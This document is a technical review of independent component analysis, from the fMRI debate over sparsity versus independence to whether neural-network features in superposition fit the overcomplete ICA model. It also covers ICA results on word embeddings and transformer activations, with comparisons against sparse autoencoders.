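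Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity mattered more than independence to the success of Infomax and FastICA. In one example, with active regions covering 15% and 20% of the maps, both algorithms failed when the maps were independent and succeeded when the regions did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. With regions covering 4% and 5%, both succeeded at every position of the regions. Over repeated runs with larger regions, however, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, while Infomax did well only when the regions barely overlapped.

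Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that an ICA source is the whole map, including its background. The larger regions gave sources with two-peaked distributions and almost no excess kurtosis, which the default versions of Infomax and FastICA are not designed to separate. The team repeated the simulations with independent samples and added two algorithms: a version of Infomax for sub-Gaussian sources, and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many distributions. The table gives the average errors, where zero is perfect and values below 0.1 are good.

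| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Default Infomax | FastICA | Sub-Gaussian Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| About 95% | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The third row is the best evidence that ICA does not need sparsity. About half the pixels belong to each peak, so these sources are not sparse around any value, yet two of the algorithms separate them. The last row, which Calhoun and colleagues emphasise, is less convincing. When 95% of the pixels are active, the other 5% are the rare, extreme values, so the source is still sparse around its usual value. Calhoun and colleagues note that sparsity depends on which value one treats as zero.

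Their simulations contain only independent sources, so they do not explain why Infomax improved when Daubechies and colleagues moved the regions apart. Low kurtosis cannot explain the improvement either, because the kurtosis did not change. Each side seems partly right, because the likelihood in default Infomax has two parts, one that penalises dependence and one that penalises any departure from the sparse distribution it assumes.

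The teams also disagreed about an example in which each sample lies mostly along one of two directions. Daubechies and colleagues described its components as Gaussian and argued that only sparsity could explain why ICA separated them. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with excess kurtosis of about 3, and they are right that ICA can use this non-Gaussianity. Daubechies and colleagues are right that the sources are dependent, since exactly one is drawn from its wide Gaussian in each sample, but the true directions still maximise kurtosis, so ICA algorithms find them.

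Daubechies and colleagues also scanned three volunteers who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering a third of a disk. The wedges were separate, overlapped just enough to be independent within the disk, or overlapped more. Scans with one wedge at a time showed which voxels each wedge activated. ICA was hardly more accurate in the independent case. In most cases it became more accurate when the researchers included more of the brain around the area that responded to the disk, which made the active regions a smaller share of the data.

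Besides making the sources sparser, including more of the brain gave the algorithms more samples and could turn a sub-Gaussian source into the strongly super-Gaussian kind that default Infomax assumes. An idealised on/off source has an excess kurtosis of −1.5 when it is active in a third of the voxels and 15 when it is active in 5% of them. Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the scans with algorithms suited to sub-Gaussian sources, which could have distinguished these explanations.

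## Do features in superposition fit the overcomplete ICA model?

With an error term added, Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis is an ICA model:

x = As + e.

Here x is the activation vector of one layer, s contains the strengths of k features, the columns of A are the features' directions, and e is the remainder. The theorems on overcomplete ICA apply if the features add linearly, their directions are fixed and no two are parallel, and their strengths are non-Gaussian and independent. Most of these assumptions are plausible for many features, although each has exceptions, and independence is the hardest to defend.

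### Do features add up?

Klindt and colleagues tested additivity on images. They added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the activations for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the activations for the combined picture significantly more than the two separate pictures resembled each other (p < 10⁻⁵). Adding the pictures' pixels had no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the test cannot distinguish a sum from an average.

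They also found that the activations for "elephant", plus those for "pink ball", minus those for "ball", were close to the activations for "pink elephant". In this example, "pink" has roughly the same direction for both objects, as the model requires.

A sum of directions for simple properties cannot represent which properties belong to the same object. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square contains the same four properties as a picture of a blue square and a red triangle, so the sum would give identical activations for both. Klindt and colleagues list this *binding problem* among the open questions. A network that distinguishes the pictures could have extra features such as "blue triangle", but these would depend on the features for "blue" and "triangle".

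Some features may not have a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe studies in which language models' representations of days, months and years form circles in two-dimensional subspaces. They note that the interpretation is disputed, because compressing several correlated one-dimensional features into a layer can also produce a circle.

### Does training make activations linear in the features?

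Klindt and colleagues propose a three-step framework, published in revised form as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026). First, theory predicts that a network trained to classify linearly represents the hidden variables behind its inputs. Second, sparse coding recovers these variables from the activations. Third, interpretability tests check the result, since the true variables are unknown.

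The first two steps do not quite meet. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem behind the first step assumes as many hidden variables as dimensions, whereas superposition means that there are more. Zhou and Klindt closed part of this gap with the theorem on networks that classify. The core of the proof is short. Suppose the true probability of label y is proportional to exp(wᵧᵀs), and the network's predicted probability is proportional to exp(uᵧᵀx). If training makes the two equal, then taking the logarithm of the ratio for labels y and z gives

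(uᵧ − u_z)ᵀx = (wᵧ − w_z)ᵀs.

The right-hand side is linear in the features, so the part of x that affects the predictions must be linear too.

The premise already contains much of this conclusion, since it makes the log-odds of the labels linear in the features. The theorem applies only to the layer that directly feeds the predictions, while researchers also train SAEs on earlier layers.

The probabilities can match exactly only if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent linear combinations of features that affect the labels. With fewer dimensions, the best encoding in Zhou and Klindt's theory is generally nonlinear. This is a problem for the usual explanation of superposition, in which a network has too few dimensions for the features it needs.

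An experiment tested the threshold with eight features, all of which affected the labels. With fewer than eight dimensions, an encoder with three hidden layers matched the label probabilities better than a linear encoder did, for each of three feature distributions. With eight or more, both encoders matched them nearly perfectly.

A second experiment compressed 16 features into eight dimensions, with one to three features active at a time. The encoder was linear by design, so the experiment tested only whether the features could be recovered. Given the mixing matrix, sparse regression recovered them almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder explained about half of their variance. When a dictionary-learning algorithm also had to find the matrix, the average correlation between true and recovered features was about 0.86 with one active feature, and notably lower when more were active.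 A correlation of 0.86 is modest because one active feature is the easiest case. Without noise, every data point then lies exactly on one of 16 rays. The spark condition does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the matrix.

### Are there too many features?

If exactly one source is Gaussian, a generic mixing matrix is identifiable for up to 294,528 sources at d = 768. Real dictionaries for models of this width are much smaller. O'Neill and colleagues used 16,896 directions for GPT-2 Small, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 for Pythia-160M, 32 times the model's width. At d = 2,304, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the bound is about 2.65 million. Some dictionaries for larger models have tens of millions of entries, but the bound grows with the square of the width and passes 20 million at about 6,300 dimensions.

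The bound applies only if one feature is Gaussian, so it also matters less than it may seem. The directions of non-Gaussian features remain identifiable even if e contains independent Gaussian noise. But if e contains nonlinear functions of the features, e is not independent of the features, and the identifiability theorems do not apply.

The size of a dictionary is also not a count of features, because the dictionary may split one feature into several entries or miss a feature.

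A more serious problem is that the bound assumes generic directions. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features often form opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons, each in its own small subspace. Triangles and pentagons put three or more directions in one plane, which violates the condition for identifiability with one Gaussian source even if k is far below the bound.

Opposite pairs break the rule against parallel columns. If two features have directions a and −a, their contribution to x is (s₁ − s₂)a, which ICA treats as one source. But if both strengths are non-negative and the features are rarely active together, the sign of s₁ − s₂ almost always indicates which one is active. Shi and colleagues show that as the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The ReLU decoder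 succeeds because it relies on the strengths being non-negative, which ICA does not assume.

### How superposition dilutes kurtosis

Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian, but each projection of x mixes many of them. Suppose every feature has variance 1 and takes the values a and −a with probability 0.001 each, and is otherwise zero. By the formula for three-valued sources, each feature has excess kurtosis (1 − 0.006)/0.002 = 497.

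Now give 7,680 such features random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions. Projecting x onto a₁ gives

a₁ᵀx = s₁ + (a₂ᵀa₁)s₂ + … + (aₖᵀa₁)sₖ.

If the feature directions are random, the squared weight (aⱼᵀa₁)² for j ≠ 1 averages 1/768 and the fourth power averages 3/(768 × 770). The variance of the projection onto a₁ is therefore about 1 + 7,679/768 ≈ 11. Its fourth cumulant is about 497 × (1 + 0.039) ≈ 516, almost all from s₁. Dividing by 11² gives an excess kurtosis of about 4.3. For a projection onto a random direction, the variance is about 10 and the fourth cumulant is about 19, so the excess kurtosis is about 0.19.

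The table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with 768 dimensions.

| Features | Each active on | Excess kurtosis along a feature's direction | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,680 | 0.2% of inputs | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| 7,680 | 1% | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 76,800 | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 76,800 | 1% | 0.013 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the feature directions stand out because an active feature moves the projection onto its direction by 6.7 standard deviations. In the last row, distinguishing a feature's direction from a random one at two standard errors takes about a million samples, even if we know which direction to test.

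These figures assume equal variances, and weaker features are much harder to detect from kurtosis. In the first row's setting, a feature with a tenth of the usual variance has an excess kurtosis of 0.24 along its direction, barely above the background of 0.19. ICA based on kurtosis would tend to find strong, rare features first and could miss weak ones, even though the exact distribution of x still determines their directions.

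### What independence would mean for features

If "written in French" and "mentions Paris" are independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, they must be active together on exactly 0.01%. This is unlikely to hold in real text.

How much harm does dependence do? For rare on/off features, we can work out the answer. Take a small group of features that depend on one another but not on the rest. Let P_c be the probability of each combination c of active features, and let v_c be the sum of the directions in that combination. If the group is usually inactive, its contribution to the logarithm of the characteristic function of x is

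log(1 + Σ_c P_c(exp(itᵀv_c) − 1)) ≈ Σ_c P_c(exp(itᵀv_c) − 1).

To the same approximation, each term on the right matches the contribution of an independent on/off source along v_c, so each common combination acts like a separate source.

Rare features that exclude each other nearly fit the model, because each combination that occurs contains only one feature. If "French" and "German" are each active on 0.1% of inputs and never together, their correlation is only −0.001. The approximation fails if the group as a whole is not rare. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 such features is active on every input, the number of active features is always 1, whereas it would have a variance of about 1 if the features were independent.

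Hierarchical features fit the model less well. Suppose "animal" is active on 2% of inputs and "dog" on 0.5%, always together with "animal". Their correlation is about 0.5. They contribute a_animal to x when only "animal" is active, and a_animal + a_dog when both are. ICA would therefore tend to return one source for dogs and another for animals other than dogs. Sparse coding would also favour this description, because it needs one active source for a dog instead of two. Shi and colleagues list a similar outcome, *absorption*, among the known failures of SAEs. This outcome is not necessarily a statistical error, since the recovered sources give the same x as the original features and are nearly independent.

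Features that often occur together produce extra sources. If "cat" and "car" are each active on 1% of inputs and together on 0.5%, x looks almost as if it had three independent sources: cat, car and cat+car, each active on 0.5% of inputs. With this much co-occurrence, the independence assumption favors treating cat+car as a feature, although it was supposed to explain why cat+car is not one.

The circle of weekdays shows that non-Gaussian strengths are not enough. Suppose 1% of inputs mention a day, with all seven days equally likely, and the days are equally spaced on a circle. The excess kurtosis is then 147 in every direction of the plane, and the other cumulants up to order six are also the same in every direction. We could describe the circle with two dependent sources, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, but their axes would be arbitrary. We could also use seven nearly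 independent on/off sources, one per day, but their directions can only be found from cumulants of order seven or higher. Sparse coding finds the seven-day description much more easily, because each day is a single active source.

Measurements on text suggest that dependence between features also affects their directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small models to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. The models arranged the word directions according to which words occur together. Interference between active features could then strengthen their readouts, while ReLUs suppressed false positives. The words are known inputs and not features of a trained language model, but the result casts doubt on the assumptions that features are independent and that their directions are random.

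Features can sometimes be recovered even when they are mildly dependent. In a simulation with five features and five neurons, Zhou and Klindt trained networks in which each neuron should learn one feature. Adding dependence with a correlation parameter of 0.5 reduced the average correlation between neurons and features only from 0.994 to 0.968. However, with as many neurons as features, the simulation did not involve superposition, and the training method used non-negative activations and a penalty on large weights instead of ICA. Theorems based on the weaker assumptions of mean independence or independent subspaces allow some dependence, but they also cover only the complete case.

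### When a sparse autoencoder misses the true features

Even independent features that obey x = As exactly can be out of reach. Cui and colleagues analyse an SAE whose encoder weights are the transpose of its decoder weights, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. They assume that features are independent and non-negative. If the SAE learns the true directions, it estimates the strengths as

ŝ = ReLU(AᵀAs).

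In one of their examples, three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart and the true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses two active features. Part of this loss is unavoidable. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) give exactly the same x, and no decoder can distinguish them from the true ones. But sparse coding would find this exact two-feature explanation, which the SAE fails to do.

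In another example, two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.2 and 0, which Cui and colleagues call *feature shrinking*. Here the data contain only the difference between the strengths, so a better encoder would not help.

If at most one feature is active at a time and no two directions have a positive inner product, the formula gives the exact strengths. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery requires extreme sparsity. This holds for their encoder but not in general, since sparse coding can recover several active features at once if the spark is large enough.

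They also state that the true directions always minimise the reconstruction error when the features form opposite pairs or polygons, provided the dictionary is large enough. That cannot be right in general. With ReLU and no sparsity penalty, any d perpendicular directions together with their opposites reconstruct every x perfectly, because

ReLU(uᵀx)u − ReLU(−uᵀx)u = (uᵀx)u

for each direction u. In the example with three features, a dictionary with four entries can therefore have zero error, while the true directions do not. The same construction contradicts their claim that the true directions are the only optimum under extreme sparsity: if four features lie along two perpendicular axes and their opposites, rotating all four dictionary entries together also gives zero error. These counterexamples strengthen the broader warning that good reconstruction alone does not identify the features.

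In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each SAE entry responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. This agrees with their theory but does not test it closely, because at most 40 non-zero directions in 20 dimensions can have no positive inner products with each other, so some of the 200 features must have them.

They also propose weighting some parts of the reconstruction error more than others. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average score on an automated interpretability test by about 3.8 percentage points. Pythia's true features are unknown, so we can't tell from this test whether the weighted SAE recovered more of them.

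### A unique answer is not evidence for the model

An identifiability theorem assumes, but does not prove, that x is a sum of independent sources along fixed directions. Under that assumption, no different set of directions explains x equally well.

Independence makes testable predictions. With 24,576 independent features in 768 dimensions, about 19 million parameters (a direction and a weight for each feature) must account for some 14.6 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants. A low reconstruction error tests none of these predictions. It is also not strong evidence of fixed directions, because an SAE can approximate a curved surface with many small flat patches, as Nelson and colleagues describe. Each patch uses a few dictionary entries, none of which needs to be a feature of the network.

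Interpretability is not a decisive test either. Klindt and colleagues assume that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them, which is reasonable for "elephant" and "elephant or ball" but less clear for "dog" and "animal other than a dog". They note that human judgements depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

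Comparing different networks gives somewhat better evidence. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can represent the same features and still have very different activations. If each compresses the same 7,680 uncorrelated features into 768 dimensions along its own random directions, a standard similarity score between their activations is only about 0.09, where 1 means a perfect match. If the superposition hypothesis is right, recovered features should therefore match better across networks than raw activations do. Liu and colleagues found this for SAEs trained on existing vision and language models. But networks that merely group inputs in similar ways could also produce matching sparse codes, even if the groups are not linear features.

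Zhou and Klindt compared individual neurons instead. In all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models, neurons that were easier to interpret were more likely to have a close match in the other model. The pattern was weaker in three language models, and the correlations in recordings from two macaques were positive but not statistically significant. Shared neurons are consistent with different networks recovering the same hidden variables, but this comparison does not show whether those variables are independent.

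Interventions can show whether a network uses a representation. In the studies of circular features that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers changed models' answers on two tasks by replacing the activations in two-dimensional subspaces. This is good evidence that the models use those subspaces, but it does not show whether each one contains two features, seven or a single circular one.

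## What has ICA found in word embeddings and transformer activations?

A *word embedding* is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. An algorithm learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. To apply ICA, researchers treat each word as a sample and each number as a measurement. A mixing direction stands for a property that words can share, and its source gives how strongly each word has that property.

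*WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010) applied ICA to tables of how often words occur in different contexts, before learned embeddings were common. Later studies use learned embeddings and estimate as many components as there are dimensions, which is the complete case that Comon's theorem covers.

### Can people name the components?

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) trained 512-dimensional embeddings on news and parliamentary text and used FastICA to find 512 components. They ran a *word intruder test*, in which a judge sees the four words that score highest on a component, mixed with an intruder that scores high on a different component. If the component has a clear meaning, the intruder should be easy to spot. ICA does not determine a component's sign, so they tested both ends of each one, for a total of 1,024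 tests. Random guessing would find the intruder in about 205 of them.

| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 317 | Not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | Not tested | 524 |

Musil and Mareček put the highest possible score at about 50%, because most components have a clear meaning at only one end. But guesses at the other end would be right a fifth of the time, so if every component had one clear end, the score would be about 60%. Corrected for guessing, the human scores imply about 276 ends with a clear meaning for ICA, just over half the number of components, and about 141 for the original dimensions.

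About 70% of the components were one-sided, meaning that most of the words they dominate lie at the same end. We would expect this of a property that only a few words have. Multiplying two components also gave sensible results. The words with the highest product of "sound" and "animals" included *growl*, *barking* and *purr*. Other components, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David, reflected the news corpus more than the language.

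### Do the same components appear in different languages?

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA separately to 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words from each of seven languages. They then used translated words to match each English component with the most similar component in every other language. Many pairs matched well, including components for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. Components from PCA matched much less clearly. They also found similar ICA matches between English word embeddings and activations of the language model BERT, and among five image models.

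To measure this, they used the matched components to translate English words into five languages and counted how often the top answer was correct. They compared ICA with two supervised methods, which learn a map between languages from translated pairs. They also repeated the test after distorting every embedding with a random rotation and rescaling.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random distortion |
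|---|---|---|
| Least squares (supervised) | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Rotation only (supervised) | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The distortion barely affects ICA, as the theory predicts. If a matrix Q distorts the data, x = As becomes Qx = (QA)s, and the sources stay the same. ICA's performance is comparable only to that of the rotation method, and only after distortion. On the original embeddings, ICA is far behind both supervised methods, so Yamagiwa and colleagues are too broad in calling its performance comparable to theirs. Its advantage over PCA is more convincing.

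In an automatic version of the intruder test on separate English embeddings, ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older method that also rotates the data to make components easier to interpret. The score is the distance between the intruder and the top words divided by the distances among the top words.

Components that match across languages are unlikely to be arbitrary directions, but like SAE features that match across networks, they aren't necessarily independent sources. A component for ships, for example, could match simply because words for ships form a tight group in every language.

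In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) tested whether ICA finds the same components when it is rerun on one language. They ran it ten times each on English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings, again with 300 dimensions and 50,000 words, and grouped the resulting components into 300 clusters per language. They scored each cluster by the average correlation between its components minus their average correlation with components outside it. Only 118 English, 104 Chinese and 64 Japanese clusters scored above 0.8.

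Most components in each language were not highly reproducible, even on identical data. Some directions may be too close to Gaussian to identify, or the search may stop at different local solutions. The sample may also be too small, since 50,000 words is fewer than the roughly 90,000 that the d² rule for efficient algorithms suggests in 300 dimensions.

Li and colleagues then took 118 components from each language and tested which matched across languages. They found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three languages. Five people fluent in all three judged whether the matched components had similar meanings, and their answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364. Kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how many matches they accepted, although Li and colleagues interpret it as fair agreement between the components and human judgement.

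### How dependent are the fitted components?

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains between components after ICA. They fitted 300 components to embeddings of 253,854 words and computed E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] for each pair of components. These are uncorrelated with variance 1, so the average would be 1 if they were independent, and the excess over 1 is the cumulant cum(sᵢ, sᵢ, sⱼ, sⱼ).

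Many pairs of related components were clearly dependent. The average was 2.32 for a component about DNA and one about acids, and 1.93 for dishes and beer, but 0.99 for dishes and a component about statesmen and philosophers. The words that contributed most to the first average, such as *ribose* and *deoxyribose*, belong to both topics. The six largest contributors account for only about 5% of the excess over 1, so a few odd words do not explain the result.

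To check that this dependence reflects meaning, Oyama and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini the top words of each of 100 components, of its most dependent partner, and of a nearly independent component. The model judged the dependent partner to be more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the nearly independent component in 27%. When the fifth most dependent partner was used instead, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

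This is direct evidence against independence, but ICA could still have found the right directions. Suppose two true sources each have excess kurtosis κ, and their dependence comes only from a fourth-order cumulant c = cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂). Their normalised sum has excess kurtosis (κ + 3c)/2, which is higher than κ only if κ is below 3c. For the DNA and acid pair, c is 1.32, so sources with excess kurtosis above about 4 would still have higher kurtosis than their normalised sum.

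### Early studies of transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes a list of numbers from layer to layer for each word or word fragment (*token*) in a text. Each layer reads this list, called the *residual stream*, and adds to it. Unlike a word embedding, the residual stream depends on the preceding text, so the same word can give many samples.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, kept closer to word embeddings by giving two sizes of the language model Llama 3 one word at a time. They put each of 250,000 words into the prompt "The meaning of the word …" and recorded the activation at layer 8. The activations had 4,096 dimensions in the smaller model and 8,192 in the larger one, and PCA reduced them to 512 or 1,024 before ICA. They then used GPT-4o to name the components. In the larger model, they found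 more than 20 components for particular languages, more than 15 for types of places and more than 40 related to computer code.

These examples suggest that ICA can find readable directions in a large model, but Musil and Mareček did not compare them with results from another method. They also used PCA to remove at least three quarters of the dimensions before running ICA. As in brain imaging, PCA can discard weak non-Gaussian sources.

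Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had already used ICA as a baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the papers that made SAEs popular. They studied small language models from the Pythia family and scored 150 directions per method and layer with the same kind of automated test as O'Neill and colleagues. In this test, one language model writes an explanation of a direction, another predicts the direction's activity from that explanation, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

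SAEs scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which also included PCA, random directions and the model's own dimensions. By layer 4 the SAEs' score was comparable to ICA's, and in the final layer SAEs offered little improvement. Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly, but trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million. They also found that directions with higher kurtosis tended to have higher scores, though the correlation was weak (0.24 in the text, 0.15 in the accompanying table).

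### ICA Lens

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this baseline made ICA look worse than it is, because it used a standard FastICA program that often fails on transformer activations. They developed a more reliable procedure and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected a million residual-stream activations from a varied collection of texts. They made three changes to FastICA:

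- *Row normalisation.* They divide each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. Without this step, a few tokens with extremely large activations can dominate the fit.
- *A relaxed convergence rule.* FastICA normally succeeds only when every component has almost stopped moving. If this fails, Liu and Han accept a fit in which 95% of components have stopped, and they flag the rest as unstable.
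- *Refitting.* If a layer fails both rules, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows the effect of the first two changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, before any refitting.

| Activations | Rule | Accepted layers | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Strict | 2 | 3,492 |
| Raw | Relaxed | 6 | 2,954 |
| Normalised | Strict | 8 | 3,107 |
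| Normalised | Relaxed | 10 | 2,741 |

Most of the rise from 2 layers to 10 comes from normalisation, which gives 8 even under the strict rule. The relaxed rule adds the other two by lowering the standard.

Convergence is also weak evidence that the directions are right. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. A thousand samples are too few to reliably determine 768 directions in 768 dimensions. At that sample size, a direction that points at one activation has an excess kurtosis of almost 600, so an algorithm can easily converge to directions that reflect chance.

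### Kurtosis and readable components

In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, the directions of publicly available SAEs had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. The ICA result is expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not reward kurtosis directly. This result fits the theoretical link between sparse coding and ICA with super-Gaussian sources.

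Liu and Han next sampled 50 components at random from each model. Expert annotators studied the texts where each component was strongest, wrote a label and tested it on new sentences. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and could not explain the other 8. About a third responded mainly to particular words, such as "after". Others responded to phrases, topics or repetition earlier in the text.

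One component in layer 10 of GPT-2, for example, seems to detect discussion of video games. It scored 21.5 at a token in a sentence that begins "Don't fight before dragon", but only 0.16 in a sentence with the same structure about waiting for guests before dinner.

A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing sentences that should activate each component and similar ones that should not. This expert judged 121 labels to be supported and 6 partly supported. Because the labels held up on new sentences, these components are unlikely to be only chance features of the fitted data. But the second expert knew the original labels. Both audits also covered only ICA components, so we can't tell how many random or SAE directions would have passed the same checks.

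The full list of sampled components also shows a limit of the method. Ten of them have excess kurtosis below 1.5. The annotators labelled only one of these ten with high confidence and could not explain six at all. We would expect this if ICA returns some nearly Gaussian directions only because it has to return a fixed number of components.

Components with high kurtosis may also be simpler. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs to respond, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Such components are easier to explain from a few examples, which may be why kurtosis and interpretability scores are correlated. So ICA components are easy to label partly because ICA finds this kind of feature most readily.

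### Comparing ICA with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han tested the usefulness of ICA components with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. In *sparse probing*, a simple classifier must recognise a property of a text, such as its news category, from only the few features whose activations differ most between texts with and without the property. Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative feature, and averaged results over eight datasets and two layers per model. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In one layer of Gemma, it did better than SAEs with small dictionaries.

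*Targeted probe perturbation* removes the features most associated with one category and checks whether this disrupts the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of features, but the SAEs matched ICA, and sometimes did better, when it removed more.

Liu and Han caution against reading too much into this second test, citing a 2026 audit by David Chanin that found it sensitive to its settings. The comparison is also uneven because removing ten of 768 components is a larger intervention than removing ten entries from a dictionary of many thousands. Both tests measure whether directions are useful for classifying text, and a direction that mixes several sources can also be useful for that.

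To check whether ICA and the SAE find the same directions, Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Most matches were moderate. The table gives the lowest, middle and highest similarities among the components they sampled for labelling.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
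| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

For comparison, a random direction in 768 dimensions has a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 other random directions, and one in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a best match of about 0.09 among 16,000. The middle values are therefore well above chance, but the lowest are no better than chance. The nearest SAE feature was active on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component in each model's middle and highest examples, but not in its lowest-overlap example.

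Even a cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees, so a typical ICA direction does not match any single SAE direction. In an example sentence about a visit to a bank, several ICA components responded across a span of related words, including "deposit", "check" and "cash", while most SAE features responded to one word or a few neighbouring ones. The partial overlap does not show which method is closer to the true features. Both favour heavy-tailed directions, so they could agree on a direction that is not a source, and each could miss different sources.

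ICA remains a minor method in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives it one short subsection among the alternatives to SAEs.

### How the procedure departs from the ICA model

Row normalisation replaces x by x/|x|, where |x| is the length of x. If x = As, the new data are

x/|x| = A(s/|x|).

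Normalisation leaves the directions unchanged but divides every source by a number that depends on all of them. This nonlinear step can make independent sources dependent. For example, with two sources along perpendicular directions of length 1, the squares of the normalised sources always add up to 1, so each normalised source determines the size of the other.

The effect is weaker when many sources contribute to the length. If 768 independent sources have perpendicular directions, equal variance and excess kurtosis κ, the standard deviation of |x|² divided by its mean is √((κ + 2)/768). This ratio is about 20% for κ = 30 and about 80% for κ = 497, the value for a feature that is active on 0.2% of inputs. Normalisation therefore changes the model most when features are very sparse.

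Dividing each activation by its length could also bring the data closer to the ICA model. If all the sources in an activation share a varying scale σ, so that x = σAs, the division removes σ and the dependence it causes. We cannot tell in advance which effect is larger. Either way, the components describe a feature's strength relative to the whole activation rather than its absolute strength.

A more basic limit is that standard ICA returns at most d components, as Liu and Han acknowledge, so it can find no more than 768 directions in a layer of GPT-2 Small. If the superposition hypothesis is right, ICA must miss most features. The directions it does find may also be slightly wrong, because whitening cannot make more than d true directions perpendicular. Liu and Han suggest overcomplete ICA as a next step.

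### Tests for true sources

Three tests would give better evidence of true sources than readable labels do.

The first is to divide the documents into two halves, run ICA several times on each, and match the components by their correlation on a third set of documents. Splitting by document matters because tokens from the same document are too similar to count as new data. Li and colleagues' repeated runs tested only the effect of random starts. Running the same procedure on Gaussian data with the same covariance would show how many matches arise by chance.

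Residual dependence is also easy to measure. Oyama and colleagues' statistic E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] can be computed for activations as well as embeddings, and 768 components give 294,528 pairs. If two components are independent and each has excess kurtosis 30, the average over a million independent samples has a standard error of about 0.03, so values like those for DNA and acids would be easy to detect. At an excess kurtosis of 300 the standard error is about 0.3, so very sparse components need more data.

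The third test is to add a multiple of a known direction v to a random 0.1% of activations and see whether ICA recovers v. This planted source has excess kurtosis of about 1,000. Consider the projection that shows it best, and suppose the rest of that projection is close to Gaussian. The projection's excess kurtosis is then about 10 if the source accounts for 10% of its variance, but only about 0.1 if it accounts for 1%. Varying the strength of the source would show how strong a feature must be for ICA to recover it, and planting the source before row normalisation would show whether that step helps.

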